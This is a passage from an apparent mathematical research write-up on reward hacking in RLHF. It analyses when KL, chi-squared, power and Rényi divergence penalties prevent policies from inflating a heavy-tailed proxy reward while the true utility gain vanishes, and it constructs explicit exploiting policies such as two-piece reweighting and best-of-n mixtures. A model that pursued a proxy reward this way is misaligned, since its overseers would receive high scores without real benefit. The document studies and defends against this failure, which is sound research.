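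For power divergences, Kruse and colleagues compare how fast the densities decay. In terms of tail indices, their result is that an order-p ball around a distribution with index a contains power laws with index above a/q and excludes those below it. A chi-squared ball can thus halve the tail index. The result agrees with the moment condition except at the boundary. If a = 3, every power law in the chi-squared ball has an index of at least 1.5 and hence a finite mean, but if a = 1.5, the ball contains power laws with an index of 0.9, whose means are infinite.

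As the order goes to infinity, the penalty becomes a hard cap on w. Kruse and colleagues note that in the worst case w is then zero below a threshold and at its largest permitted value above it, which gives the risk measure conditional value at risk. Since q = 1 in this limit, an optimum exists whenever the mean is finite. This includes the rare rewards with tail index 1 and a finite mean, for which no finite order has an optimum.

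Kruse and colleagues consider power divergences too optimistic for a risk manager, who cannot tell a lognormal tail from a power law with limited data. Around a lognormal model, a power-divergence ball contains somewhat heavier lognormal tails (for chi-squared, up to twice the variance of the logarithm) but no power laws. A reward designer need not share this objection. Kruse and colleagues also consider KL too pessimistic, because it makes the worst case infinite, so they construct divergences that lie between the two. For a lognormal variable whose logarithm has variance 1/2, the function inside the divergence's expectation grows like w·exp(θ√(log w)) with θ above 1. This is faster than w log w and slower than any power w^p with p above 1, and it still keeps the largest expected loss finite. A power divergence is therefore a stronger penalty than lognormal error requires, whereas Pareto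 error requires a power divergence of high enough order.

Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, compute the largest probability of exceeding a level x under any distribution in the ball of radius δ. Let P be the probability of exceeding x under the reference model. For large x, the largest probability is approximately as follows.

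| Divergence | Largest probability of exceeding x | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | √(δP) | a/2 |
| Order p | proportional to P^(1/q) | a/q |
| KL | δ/(a·log x) | none: slower than any power |
| Jensen–Shannon | a positive constant | none: does not decay |

The Jensen–Shannon row reflects the bounded slope that this divergence shares with the orders below one.

Birghila and colleagues maximize the tail probability separately at each x, so the resulting envelope need not be the tail of any single distribution in the ball. Its integral still bounds the expected reward, because the mean of a non-negative reward is the integral of Pr(U > x). This bound is finite when a/q exceeds 1, in agreement with the moment condition. At the boundary, where a/q = 1, the bound can be infinite even when an optimum exists. For the earlier example with tail (e/t)²/(log t)², the envelope decays like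 1/(x log x), so its integral is infinite, but E[U²] is finite and the chi-squared penalty has an optimum.

A real tail can be hard to place in the table of orders. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest 5% of 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims and estimate a tail index of 2.03, which is barely large enough for an optimum to exist under chi-squared. They choose the order 2.86 so that the worst-case tail matches the heavy end of a 95% confidence interval for 1/a. That order implies an interval for the tail index from about 1.3 to about 4.4. An optimum requires an order above 4.1 at the heavy end of this interval, but only above 1.3 at the light end.

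### Rényi budgets and Rényi penalties

Birghila and colleagues obtain the same index, a/q, for Rényi balls as for power-divergence balls. The indices must match because a cap on one divergence is also a cap on the other. For the same reason, a Rényi budget has an optimum under the same moment condition.

If the Rényi divergence is instead subtracted from the reward, the objective is unbounded for every heavy-tailed reward, as already shown for Pareto rewards. Conditioning the base policy on U ≥ t incurs a penalty of β·log(1/P) at every order, where P is now Pr(U ≥ t), and raises the expected reward to at least t. If the tail is heavy, P eventually exceeds e^(−st) for any positive s. Setting s = 1/(2β) makes the penalty at most t/2, so the objective is at least t/2, which grows without bound as t increases. This covers lognormal rewards and Weibull rewards with shape parameter below one, even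 though all their moments are finite and every Rényi budget on them has an optimum.

In penalty form, raising the order of the Rényi divergence therefore gives no protection beyond that of KL. For example, when the reward is exponential, with Pr(U > t) = e^(−t), the same conditioning policies make the Rényi objective unbounded for β below 1. For β above 1 the objective has an upper bound, because a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL. The threshold is β = 1, as it is for a KL penalty.

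When the reward has a Pareto distribution with tail index 3 and minimum 1, and the divergence has order 2, we can calculate the optimum exactly. For a chi-squared budget of up to 3, the best expected reward is 1.5 + √(0.75χ²). For larger budgets, the optimal weights are proportional to (U − t)₊ with t above 1, the expected reward is 3t, and 1 + χ² = 4t³. The last two columns of the table show the expected reward minus each divergence, with β = 1.

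| Chi-squared budget | Rényi divergence | Best expected reward | Reward minus Rényi | Reward minus D_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.33 | 0.29 | 2.0 | 1.71 | 1.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 3.0 | 1.61 | 1.5 |
| 31 | 3.47 | 6.0 | 2.53 | −9.5 |
| 3,999 | 8.29 | 30 | 21.7 | −1,970 |
| about 4 million | 15.2 | 300 | 285 | about −2 million |

With D_2, the objective peaks at a chi-squared divergence of 0.75 and then keeps falling. With the Rényi divergence, it has a small peak at 0.33, dips, and then rises without limit. The best reward eventually grows exponentially in the Rényi budget, which is faster than a penalty linear in that budget. The usual correspondence between budgets and penalties depends on the best reward being a concave function of the budget, and this condition fails when the budget is measured in Rényi divergence.

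Training with a Rényi penalty might look stable, because an optimizer that starts at the base policy and takes small steps could stop at the small peak. But the peak is only a local maximum, and in this example it disappears when β is below the standard deviation of U, about 0.87. To get the protection of a power divergence, a designer should therefore cap the Rényi divergence or subtract D_p itself.

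### What the theory of Rényi-constrained RLHF covers

Zhang and colleagues use a budget form, which avoids this failure. They state one result on the shape of the optimal policy and another, under very different assumptions about the tail, on the size of the proxy gain.

The result that the optimal weights are proportional to (U − t)₊^(1/(p−1)) assumes that the reward has a finite moment of order q. The proof turns a Rényi budget of ε into the condition E[w^p] ≤ e^((p−1)ε), uses Hölder's inequality to show that every permitted policy has a finite expected reward, and then applies the standard optimality conditions for a convex problem. These steps assume that an optimum exists, but a short argument shows that it does. As the threshold t rises from minus infinity towards the highest possible reward, the policy's Rényi divergence goes continuously from zero to its value when all the probability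 sits on the highest rewards. Some threshold therefore gives a policy that uses exactly the whole budget, and that policy is optimal because the problem is convex.

This result covers Pareto rewards with a > q, whereas the guarantee on the proxy gain, as noted earlier, excludes every power law. It requires a sub-Weibull tail, meaning that E[exp(|U − E[U]|^θ/C^θ)] ≤ 2 for some positive θ and C. Every policy with Rényi divergence D then has a proxy gain of at most

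C·(2^(1/θ)·(D + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends only on the order and on θ.

The proof uses an intermediate divergence, E[w·(log(w + A))^(1/θ)] with a constant A of at least 1. This divergence bounds the expected reward of a sub-Weibull variable, and a power of the Rényi divergence plus a constant bounds the intermediate divergence. The intermediate divergence is close, apart from constants, to the one Kruse and colleagues built for Weibull models in 2015, which grows like w times a power of log w. Both constructions use the fact that a sub-Weibull reward needs a penalty only somewhat stronger than KL. This is also why the guarantee holds at every Rényi order above 1, whereas a Pareto reward requires an order above a/(a − 1).

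The two tails also differ in how fast the proxy reward can grow with the budget. Under the sub-Weibull assumption the bound grows like ε^(1/θ), a power of the Rényi budget. For a Pareto reward with a > q, Hölder's inequality gives a substitute that Zhang and colleagues do not state:

E[wU] ≤ e^(ε/q) · (E[U₊^q])^(1/q).

This bound grows exponentially in ε. It is loose. In the last row of the table above, it gives about 3,460, while the best reward is 300. But the best reward also grows exponentially, as e^(ε/a). A Rényi budget that seems moderate can therefore allow a very large proxy reward when the tail is a power law.

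The sub-Weibull bound is loose at small budgets because it never falls below 2C, even for a policy identical to the base policy. It implies that the proxy gain is finite at each budget, but the moment condition is what implies that the gain goes to zero as the budget goes to zero.

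## What happens to the KL construction under a power divergence

The moment condition determines when the proxy reward can grow without limit, but not which policies make it do so. Kwa and colleagues construct such policies for KL, and their construction is simple enough that we can calculate its penalty under any other divergence. For a Pareto proxy reward with tail index a, the penalty under a divergence of order p goes to zero exactly when a is below q. Except where a source is named, we derived the power-divergence results in this section ourselves, and the reader can check them.

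### The two-piece policy and its KL cost

Choose a constant c and a threshold t larger than c. Under the base policy, outputs with U > t have a small total probability P. The new policy raises this total to c/t and lowers the total for all other outputs to 1 − c/t. Within each group, the outputs keep their relative probabilities. The density ratio therefore takes only two values:

w = (c/t)/P where U > t, and w = (1 − c/t)/(1 − P) elsewhere.

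The policy moves a probability of c/t − P from the lower group to the upper one, so the proxy gain is

(c/t − P)·(E[U | U > t] − E[U | U ≤ t]).

Kwa and colleagues shift the reward so that E[U] = 0, which makes the lower average negative. The upper average is above t, so the gain exceeds c − tP. If U has a finite mean, tP goes to zero as t grows, and the gain is at least c in the limit. For a Pareto reward, the upper average is at/(a − 1), so the gain tends to ca/(a − 1), which is 1.5c for a = 3 and 3c for a = 1.5.

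Since w is constant on each group, the KL divergence has only two terms:

(c/t)·log((c/t)/P) + (1 − c/t)·log((1 − c/t)/(1 − P)).

The second term goes to zero because both probabilities in it approach 1. The first term is at most (c/t)·log(1/P). For a heavy tail and any positive s, P exceeds e^(−st) once t is large enough, so log(1/P) is below st and the first term is below cs. Because s can be as small as we like, the KL divergence goes to zero. The proof uses the heavy tail only here, to ensure that log(1/P) grows more slowly than t. For a Pareto reward, log(1/P) is a·log t.

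With a = 3, c = 1 and t = 100, the policy raises the probability of an event from one in a million to one in a hundred. The proxy gain is 1.48 and the KL divergence is 0.08. At t = 10,000, the gain is 1.50 and the divergence is 0.0017. If c increases slowly with t, the gain grows as well.

Dey and Juneja proved an earlier form of this result. Their base model is a Pareto variable U that starts at zero, with a tail index above 1, and they require a mean higher than the original. Weights proportional to exp(λU) cannot achieve this over the whole range, because their average is infinite for any positive λ. They therefore cut the distribution off at a level M, apply the weights below it, and choose λ to give the required mean. Their Proposition 1 states that both λ and the KL divergence go to zero as M grows.

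Dey and Juneja first show that the mean increases with both λ and M, so a higher cut-off requires a smaller λ. As M grows, λ must tend to 0, because otherwise the mean would go to infinity instead of staying at its required value. They then show that the normalizing constant tends to 1, so the divergence tends to 0. Nearly all the additional mean comes from a small probability just below M, so these smooth policies do almost the same thing as the two-piece policy. To leading order, their KL divergence is (a − 1)(log M)/M times the required rise in the mean, and the two-piece policy has the same rate with t in place of M.

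### The same policies under a power divergence

For the two-piece policy,

E[w^p] = (c/t)^p·P^(1−p) + (1 − c/t)^p·(1 − P)^(1−p).

The second term tends to 1. Subtracting 1, dividing by p(p − 1) and setting P = t^(−a) gives the leading cost:

D_p ≈ c^p·t^(a(p−1)−p) / (p(p − 1)).

The exponent of t equals (p − 1)(a − q). The penalty therefore tends to zero when a < q, tends to a constant when a = q, and grows without limit when a > q.

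A power divergence differs from KL in how it weights the density ratio above the threshold, which is c·t^(a−1). With a = 3, c = 1 and t = 100, the ratio is 10,000 and the policy produces outputs above the threshold with probability 0.01. These outputs add about 0.09 to the KL divergence, which multiplies their probability by the logarithm of the ratio, and about 100 to the chi-squared divergence, which multiplies it by the ratio itself.

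The following table gives the exact values for c = 1.

| Tail index a | Threshold t | Proxy gain | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1.48 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1.50 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.96 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.0008 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 2.68 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 2.97 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |

A higher order makes the divergence in the last two rows large again. At order 4, q is 4/3, and for a = 1.5 the divergence D_4 grows like the square root of t, from about 0.8 at t = 100 to about 8 at t = 10,000.

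For a lognormal reward, the construction fails at every order above 1. If log U is standard normal, c = 1 and t = 10,000, the KL divergence is 0.0035, but the chi-squared divergence is about 600 billion.

When a is above q, no rearrangement of the probabilities lowers the policy's divergence. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, maximize the probability of exceeding a level x over all distributions within a given KL or Rényi divergence of a reference model. The optimal density ratio takes one constant value above x and a smaller constant value below it, whatever the order of the divergence. The two-piece policy therefore has the lowest divergence of any policy that gives the outputs above t a probability of c/t. For a Pareto reward with a = 3, any policy that scores above 100 one time in a hundred has a chi-squared divergence of at least 99.98.

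Even where chi-squared fails, it slows the growth of the proxy reward. For a fixed divergence, the largest possible c grows like t^(1−a/q), which for chi-squared and a = 1.5 is the fourth root of t. With a threshold of 10^12 and a divergence of 0.01, the two-piece policy has a proxy gain of 300 if the divergence is chi-squared and about 900 million if it is KL.

### A version with best-of-n sampling

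Best-of-n sampling, a common method, can produce nearly the same effect as the two-piece policy. It draws n outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose a system does this with a small probability ε and otherwise returns a single draw from the base policy.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar construction to show that KL mutual information, which measures how much a choice depends on the data, is too weak to bound the expected value of the selected variable under heavy tails. They take n Weibull variables with shape parameter θ below one and select the largest with probability c/log n and a random one otherwise. As n grows, the mutual information between the selection and the variables stays bounded, but the expected value of the selected variable grows at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ−1).

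For policies and a continuous reward, the mixture has a chi-squared divergence of exactly ε²(n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about ε²n/2, whatever the distribution of the reward. Its KL divergence is at most ε(log n − 1 + 1/n). The expected maximum of n Pareto rewards is about Γ(1 − 1/a)·n^(1/a), where Γ is the gamma function, so we set ε = n^(−1/a) to keep the proxy gain roughly constant. The chi-squared divergence is then about n^(1−2/a)/2, which goes to zero as n grows exactly when a is below 2.

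With n = one million and a = 3, ε is 0.01, the proxy gain is about 1.3 and the chi-squared divergence is about 50. With a = 1.5, ε is 0.0001, so the system behaves exactly like the base policy 9,999 times out of 10,000. The proxy gain is then about 2.7 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.005.

### The Student t example

Kwa and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, so a = 3. They raise the probability of a reward above t to t^(−0.8) instead of c/t, so c in effect grows like t^0.2. The mean then grows without limit while the KL divergence still vanishes. According to their caption, raising the probability to 1/t would make the mean converge to 1. If the outputs above t keep their relative probabilities, as in the proof, the limit is 1.5, because the average reward above t is close to 1.5t.

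The tail probability of this distribution is about 1.10/t³, which gives the following costs for the policies in the illustration.

| Threshold t | New probability above t | Mean reward | KL | D_p at p = 1.25 | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 572 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 0.31 | 361,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 228 million |

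Chi-squared therefore rules out these policies at any moderate budget, but not every power divergence does. At order 1.25, q is 5, which exceeds the tail index, and the penalty falls to zero as it does under KL, only more slowly.

The policies in the illustration also incur a slightly larger penalty than necessary. Their penalty vanishes for orders below about 1.36, while policies with a fixed c have a vanishing penalty for all orders below 1.5. For orders between these two, the penalty can still vanish if c grows with t, but c must grow more slowly than t^0.2.

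### When the tail index equals q

The plain Pareto distribution with a = 2 has infinite variance, so the proxy reward is unbounded under any chi-squared budget. The two-piece policy with a single threshold t does not show this, because as t grows, its chi-squared divergence tends to c² and its proxy gain to 2c. With a divergence of 0.01, the gain is therefore about 0.2 however high the threshold is.

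To do better, the policy has to spread its additional weight over many scales of reward. Let U_T be the smaller of U and a cap T, and set

w = 1 + κ(U_T − E[U_T]), with κ = √(χ²/Var(U_T)).

This policy has a chi-squared divergence of exactly χ², and its weights are positive whenever κ is below 1. The weight is constant above the cap. The proxy gain is the covariance of w and U, which is at least κ·Var(U_T) = √(χ²·Var(U_T)). For the Pareto variable with a = 2, E[U_T²] = 1 + 2·log T and E[U_T] = 2 − 1/T, so Var(U_T) is about 2·log T − 3. The proxy gain therefore grows like the square root of log T.

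The logarithm appears because every tenfold range of rewards below T contributes the same amount, about 4.6, to E[U_T²]. The spread-out policy benefits from all these ranges at once, while the two-piece policy benefits from the rewards just above one threshold. We can let χ² shrink as T grows, for example like 1/√(log T), and the gain still goes to infinity.

But the growth is extremely slow. With a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the guaranteed gain is 0.50 for T = 10^6, 0.72 for T = 10^12 and 2.1 for T = 10^100. A gain of 10 would need a T of about 10^2172, so a designer whose reward has a tail index of exactly 2 would never see this failure in practice. At a = 1.5, by contrast, the two-piece policy has a gain of about 3 at the same divergence when t = 10,000.

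For other orders, the weight should grow like U^(q−1) up to the cap, and the gain grows like (log T)^(1/q). Spreading the weight matters even more when the tail is slightly lighter than a plain Pareto tail. If P is proportional to 1/(t²·log t), the variance is still infinite, and the spread-out policy's gain grows like the square root of log log T. Checking only the two-piece policy, whose chi-squared divergence grows like log t, would wrongly suggest that the designer is safe.

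### Whole texts and single tokens

The calculations so far concern the distribution of rewards, but a language model produces text one token at a time. To apply their theorem to language models, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each text by one of the two values of w, depending on whether its reward exceeds t. They then set the model's next-token probabilities to the conditional probabilities under this new distribution, so the model generates texts with exactly that distribution.

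Because w depends on a text only through its reward, any power divergence between the two distributions of texts equals the same divergence between the two distributions of rewards. All the penalties above therefore apply to language models, provided the designer computes the divergence on whole texts.

This proviso makes no difference for KL, because the KL divergence on whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts from the new model. The whole-text chi-squared divergence is instead a weighted sum, in which each token's chi-squared divergence is multiplied by the density ratio of the text before it. A designer who just adds up the tokens' chi-squared divergences omits these ratios, which make the penalty on an extreme text large.

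In a simple example, a model writes a string of identical tokens, and the base policy stops with probability 1/2 before each token, including the first. The reward is 2^(N/3), where N is the number of tokens, so its tail falls like t^(−3), up to a bounded factor. Suppose a new policy raises the probability of at least 20 tokens, and hence of a reward above 100, from about one in a million to 1%. The whole-text chi-squared divergence is 105, but the sum of the token-level chi-squared divergences is only 0.13, close to the KL divergence of 0.08.

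Each token in this example has a base probability of 1/2, so its chi-squared divergence cannot exceed 1, and a long text can become far more likely through many small changes. As the threshold rises, the sum of these divergences goes to zero, as the KL divergence does. The same happens for any tail index if we change the 3 in the reward formula. A chi-squared penalty on single tokens can therefore fail even when the reward has finite variance.

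The opposite error cannot occur for two-piece policies, because the density ratio of any partial text is at least 1 − c/t. The sum over tokens is therefore at most the whole-text divergence divided by 1 − c/t. When a is below 2, both versions of the penalty go to zero.

### Why the true gain vanishes

Catastrophic Goodhart requires the proxy reward to grow without limit and the true gain to go to zero. Suppose U has a regularly varying right tail with index a between 1 and q, and E[|V|^q] is finite. Then there are policies whose expected proxy reward goes to infinity while both D_p and the true gain go to zero. This holds however V and X depend on each other.

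The proof uses the two-piece policies with c = t^s, where 0 < s < 1 − a/q. The proxy gain is at least of order c, so it goes to infinity. The leading term of D_p is a constant times t^(ps + (p − 1)(a − q)), and the exponent is negative for this choice of s. A slowly varying factor in the tail grows or falls more slowly than any power of t, so D_p still goes to zero.

The true gain is E[(w − 1)V], and Hölder's inequality gives

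|E[(w − 1)V]| ≤ (E[|w − 1|^p])^(1/p) · (E[|V|^q])^(1/q).

Above the threshold, |w − 1|^p contributes less than w^p does, and its contribution goes to zero along with the leading term of the penalty. Below the threshold, |w − 1| is at most c/t, which also goes to zero. The first factor therefore goes to zero, and the second is fixed, so the true gain goes to zero.

For chi-squared, the result requires a tail index a between 1 and 2 and a true utility V with finite variance. The bound on the true gain then simplifies to √(χ²·Var(V)) and applies to every policy with that divergence. In the last row of the first table, the proxy gain is about 3, while the true gain is at most a tenth of V's standard deviation in either direction. With the spread-out policies, the same inequality extends the result to a = 2.

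The KL theorem assumes that V is light-tailed. The condition on V here is weaker, so the stronger penalty guarantees a small true gain for many kinds of true utility that the KL theorem doesn't cover.

For the two-piece policies, we can also calculate the true gain exactly. It is

(c/t − P)·(E[V | U > t] − E[V | U ≤ t]).

The outputs above the threshold can be quite harmful without adding much to the true loss, because the policy rarely produces them. If V is −10 for each of them and averages zero otherwise, the true loss at c = 1 and t = 10,000 is about 0.001.

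The loss becomes serious if the harm grows in proportion to the proxy reward. Suppose V = −U/10 whenever U is above some level, so the error there is 1.1U. The true loss is then about a tenth of the proxy gain, and it grows without limit as D_p goes to zero. This does not contradict the result, because V now has a left tail with index a and its q-th moment is infinite.

A single policy can also have infinite expected proxy reward. One example is a mixture of policies from the family above, with proxy gains of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, each with a divergence below δ, followed with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each policy contributes at least 1 to the mixture's proxy gain, so the total is infinite. The mixture's divergence is still below δ because D_p is convex, and its true gain is small because it is an average of the policies' small true gains.

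For Rényi balls, Blanchet and Murthy obtain the same worst-case tail index, a/q, as Birghila and colleagues. Blanchet and Murthy also show that every KL ball around a heavy-tailed extreme value distribution contains a distribution whose tail is at least a constant multiple of (log x)^(−3).

### Other policies with unlimited proxy reward

Like the KL theorem, the result for a below q shows that these policies exist. It does not imply that training finds them, or that every policy with a very high proxy reward has a true gain near zero.

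Unlimited proxy reward is compatible with almost any true gain. We can mix any policy that has finite D_p and true gain g with one of the two-piece policies, following the first with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01. As the threshold of the two-piece policy rises, the mixture's proxy reward goes to infinity, its true gain tends to 0.99g, and by convexity its divergence ends up no higher than that of the original policy. If V has no upper bound, g can be as large as we like, since conditioning the base policy on a high value of V gives a policy with finite divergence.

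When a is below q, the penalized objective can therefore be made arbitrarily large whether the true gain is positive, zero or negative. The objective does not favour any of these outcomes, so which one occurs depends on how the training algorithm searches.

Kwa and colleagues describe a different objective that removes this ambiguity under KL. The objective is σ(E[U]) minus the penalty, where σ is an increasing function with an upper limit, such as a sigmoid. Individual rewards remain unbounded because σ applies only to their expectation. Once the expected reward is high, increasing it further adds almost nothing, and the policy can improve its score only by reducing the divergence. All near-optimal policies then have a true gain close to zero.

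The same argument works for a power divergence when a is below q. Policies can have arbitrarily high expected reward with arbitrarily small D_p, so the highest possible score is the upper limit of σ. A policy whose score is within η of that limit must have β·D_p ≤ η. For chi-squared, with D_2 as the penalty, its true gain is at most √(2η·Var(V)/β), which goes to zero with η regardless of how the training algorithm reached the policy.

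## True gain when the error is independent of utility

Suppose the proxy reward has a tail index a above q, so that the penalized objective has an optimum at every β, and suppose the error X is independent of the true utility V. The true gain at the optimum is then positive for every β. But if the tail of V is light enough, the true gain rises to a peak as the penalty weakens and then falls back towards zero, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

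Results below with no named source are derivations the reader can check. They assume X is regularly varying with index a, and V has finite variance and is not constant.

### Why the true gain cannot be negative

The optimal weight w never falls as U rises. Let h(v) be the average weight of the outputs whose true utility is v. Because X is independent of V, these outputs have the same error distribution for every v. Raising v raises U for any given error, so h(v) never falls as v rises.

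The true gain is the covariance of w and V, which equals the covariance of h(V) and V. If V′ is an independent copy of V, this covariance is

½·E[(h(V) − h(V′))·(V − V′)].

The two factors never have opposite signs, so the true gain is never negative. Because X has no upper bound, an output with a larger V is more likely to exceed the reward threshold, however high the threshold is. So h is strictly increasing, and the true gain is strictly positive at every β.

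This argument relies on the penalty only to ensure that w never falls as U rises, so it also covers KL penalties when an optimum exists, best-of-n sampling, and policies that condition on a high reward. It does not cover every policy with a high proxy reward, since a policy could select outputs with a large error and a low V. The argument also fails if large errors tend to come with low utility, because a higher U can then indicate a lower V.

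### The closed form for chi-squared

If β is at least the gap between the average and lowest rewards, every output keeps some weight and the chi-squared optimum is w = 1 + (U − E[U])/β. The covariances of w with V and with U, and the variance of w, then give

- true gain = Cov(U, V)/β, which is Var(V)/β under independence
- proxy gain = Var(U)/β
- χ² = Var(U)/β².

Eliminating β gives

true gain = ρ·sd(V)·√χ²,

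where ρ is the correlation between U and V under the base policy. This last formula does not require independence.

As shown earlier, the true gain of any policy is at most sd(V)·√χ². A designer who could observe V would reach this limit by making the weights linear in V. The correlation between U and V is therefore the fraction of the best possible true gain that the designer gets by optimizing U instead.

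With independent error, ρ = sd(V)/sd(U), so a heavy tail reduces ρ even when the error's variance is finite. If V has variance 1 and the error X is a Pareto variable that starts at 1, ρ is 0.76 for a tail index of 3 but only 0.23 for a tail index of 2.1.

When the penalty is strong (large β), the other orders behave in much the same way. The optimal weight is close to 1 + (U − E[U])/β at ordinary rewards, and if U has a lowest value, the true gain is close to Var(V)/β. For orders above 2, this holds even when the error has infinite variance, provided that a exceeds q. For example, if the error has tail index 1.5 and the penalty has order 4, the correlation between U and V is undefined, but a strong penalty still produces a positive true gain.

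### A worked example

In this example, the utility V is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the error X is an independent Pareto variable with minimum 1 and tail index 3. Outputs with V = +1 are called good and the others bad. The proxy reward V + X has mean 1.5, variance 1.75 and minimum 0, and its correlation with V is 0.76.

The closed form applies with a chi-squared penalty when β is at least 1.5. At β = 1.5, the true gain is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.78.

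For smaller β, the optimal weight is (U − t)₊/β with a threshold t above zero. A good output clears the threshold by X − (t − 1), and a bad one by X − (t + 1). Let S(k) = E[(X − k)₊], which is 1.5 − k for k up to 1 and 1/(2k²) for larger k. The average weight must be 1, so

β = ½·[S(t − 1) + S(t + 1)],

and the true gain is

[S(t − 1) − S(t + 1)] / [S(t − 1) + S(t + 1)].

For t between 0 and 2, this ratio is largest at t = 4/3, where β is about 0.63 and the true gain is 158/185, or about 0.854. For t of at least 2, it simplifies to 2t/(t² + 1), which goes to zero as t grows.

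| β | Threshold t | Chi-squared | Proxy gain | True gain | Share of good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −13.5 | 0.008 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 83% |
| 0.63 | 1.33 | 2.2 | 1.85 | 0.854 | 93% |
| 0.28 | 2 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 0.023 | 5 | 408 | 12.7 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 0.005 | 10.1 | 3,980 | 28.6 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.00005 | 100 | 4.0 million | 298 | 0.02 | 51% |

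At β = 0.005 the policy uses only about the top thousandth of the base policy's outputs, yet 40% of its own outputs are bad. To clear the threshold, a bad output needs an error above 11.1 and a good one needs an error above 9.1. Under a Pareto tail, errors above these two levels have similar probabilities.

The true gain falls slowly as the divergence grows. For large t the chi-squared divergence is about 4t³, so the true gain is about 2·(4/χ²)^(1/3), and the divergence must grow eightfold to halve the gain. The true gain falls back to its value at β = 15 only when the chi-squared divergence reaches about 107,000. When a exceeds q, the chi-squared penalty therefore prevents the failure at small budgets but not in the limit.

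### What the correlation alone guarantees

Both of the published lower bounds on true gain under a chi-squared penalty use only the correlation ρ. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is

true gain / sd(V) ≥ (1/ρ)·[proxy gain / sd(U) − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

At a chi-squared optimum where every output keeps some weight, the proxy gain divided by sd(U) equals √χ². The right side of the bound is then the true gain divided by 1 + √(1 − ρ²), so the bound is between half and all of the true gain. In the example at β = 1.5, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.40, and the true gain is 0.67.

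Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a sharper bound. They treat the true reward as unknown except for its correlation with the proxy, and calculate the worst case for a given policy. With g for the proxy gain divided by sd(U), their bound is

true gain / sd(V) ≥ ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − g²).

χ² − g² is the part of the variance of w that a linear function of U does not explain. When every output keeps some weight, w is a linear function of U, so the second term is zero and the bound equals the true gain. In that case, the correlation alone determines the true gain, whether or not the error is independent of utility.

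Once the penalty is weak enough to remove some outputs, the bound of Liu and colleagues falls below the actual true gain. At the peak of the example, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.73, while the actual gain is 0.854. The bound reaches zero at a β of about 0.1, and at β = 0.005 it allows a true loss of about 22 standard deviations of V, while the actual true gain is 0.20. The bound is this loose because it has to cover any true utility with the same correlation, including one that is very low where the proxy reward is extreme. At weak penalties, the true gain stays positive because the error is independent of utility, which correlation alone would not ensure.

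### Why the true gain falls

The chi-squared optimum is an average of simpler policies, each of which conditions the base policy on a reward above some level u. The excess of U over t is the length of the interval of levels between t and U, so

(U − t)₊ = ∫ 1[U > u] du, integrating over u from t to infinity.

Conditioning on U > u gives the weight 1[U > u]/Pr(U > u), where 1[U > u] is 1 when U exceeds u and 0 otherwise. The optimal weight (U − t)₊/β is an average of these weights over levels u above t, where u has density Pr(U > u)/β. This density integrates to 1 because β = E[(U − t)₊].

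The true gain of an average of policies is the average of their true gains. Let G(u) = E[V | U > u] − E[V] be the true gain from conditioning on U > u. The chi-squared optimum is an average of these conditioned policies over levels u above t, so its true gain is the same average of G(u) and cannot exceed the largest of these values.

The threshold t satisfies E[(U − t)₊] = β. When U has no upper bound, the left side is positive at every finite t, so t goes to infinity as β goes to zero. (If the reward had a maximum, t would approach that maximum instead.) If G(u) goes to zero as u grows, the true gain of the optimum also goes to zero.

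Raising t removes the policy with the lowest level from the average, which increases the true gain only if that policy's gain is below the average. The true gain therefore peaks at the t where the optimum and the policy that conditions on U > t have equal true gains. In the example, this happens at t = 4/3. All good outputs and 27/343 of bad outputs clear that threshold, so conditioning has a true gain of (343 − 27)/(343 + 27) = 158/185, the same as the optimum.

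A designer with independent error can therefore safely reduce β until the first output loses all its weight, and somewhat beyond that point. Conditioning at the lowest reward removes nothing and has no true gain, so raising t from there must help. The designer can use the proxy reward alone to tell when the first output loses all its weight, but where the true gain peaks depends on V.

### Why conditioning on a high reward stops working

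Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 5, their result on conditioning, that G(u) goes to zero if X and V are independent, X is subexponential, V has a finite mean, and u^r·Pr(V > u)/Pr(X > u) goes to zero for some r > 1.

Conditioning on U > u multiplies the probability of each value v of V by a factor proportional to

Q(v) = Pr(X > u − v)/Pr(X > u).

For a Pareto error, Q(v) = (1 − v/u)^(−a) as long as u − v is at least 1. With a = 3 and u = 10, Q is 1.37 times as large for an output with V = 1 as for one with V = 0. At u = 1,000 the factor is only 1.003. If the error X were standard normal, the factor would be about 15,000 at u = 10 and would keep growing with u. High utility is therefore almost irrelevant to getting a very high score when the error is Pareto, though it is nearly essential when the error is light-tailed.

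To prove the theorem, Kwa and colleagues choose a slowly growing distance d(u) and split the values of V into four ranges.

- Below −d(u), V contributes little to the average because its mean is finite, and conditioning makes these values less likely.
- Between −d(u) and d(u), Q is close to 1, so conditioning barely changes the distribution of V.
- Between d(u) and u − d(u), a high score requires both V and X to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one very large X.
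- Above u − d(u), V nearly reaches the level by itself, which the condition on its tail makes too rare to matter.

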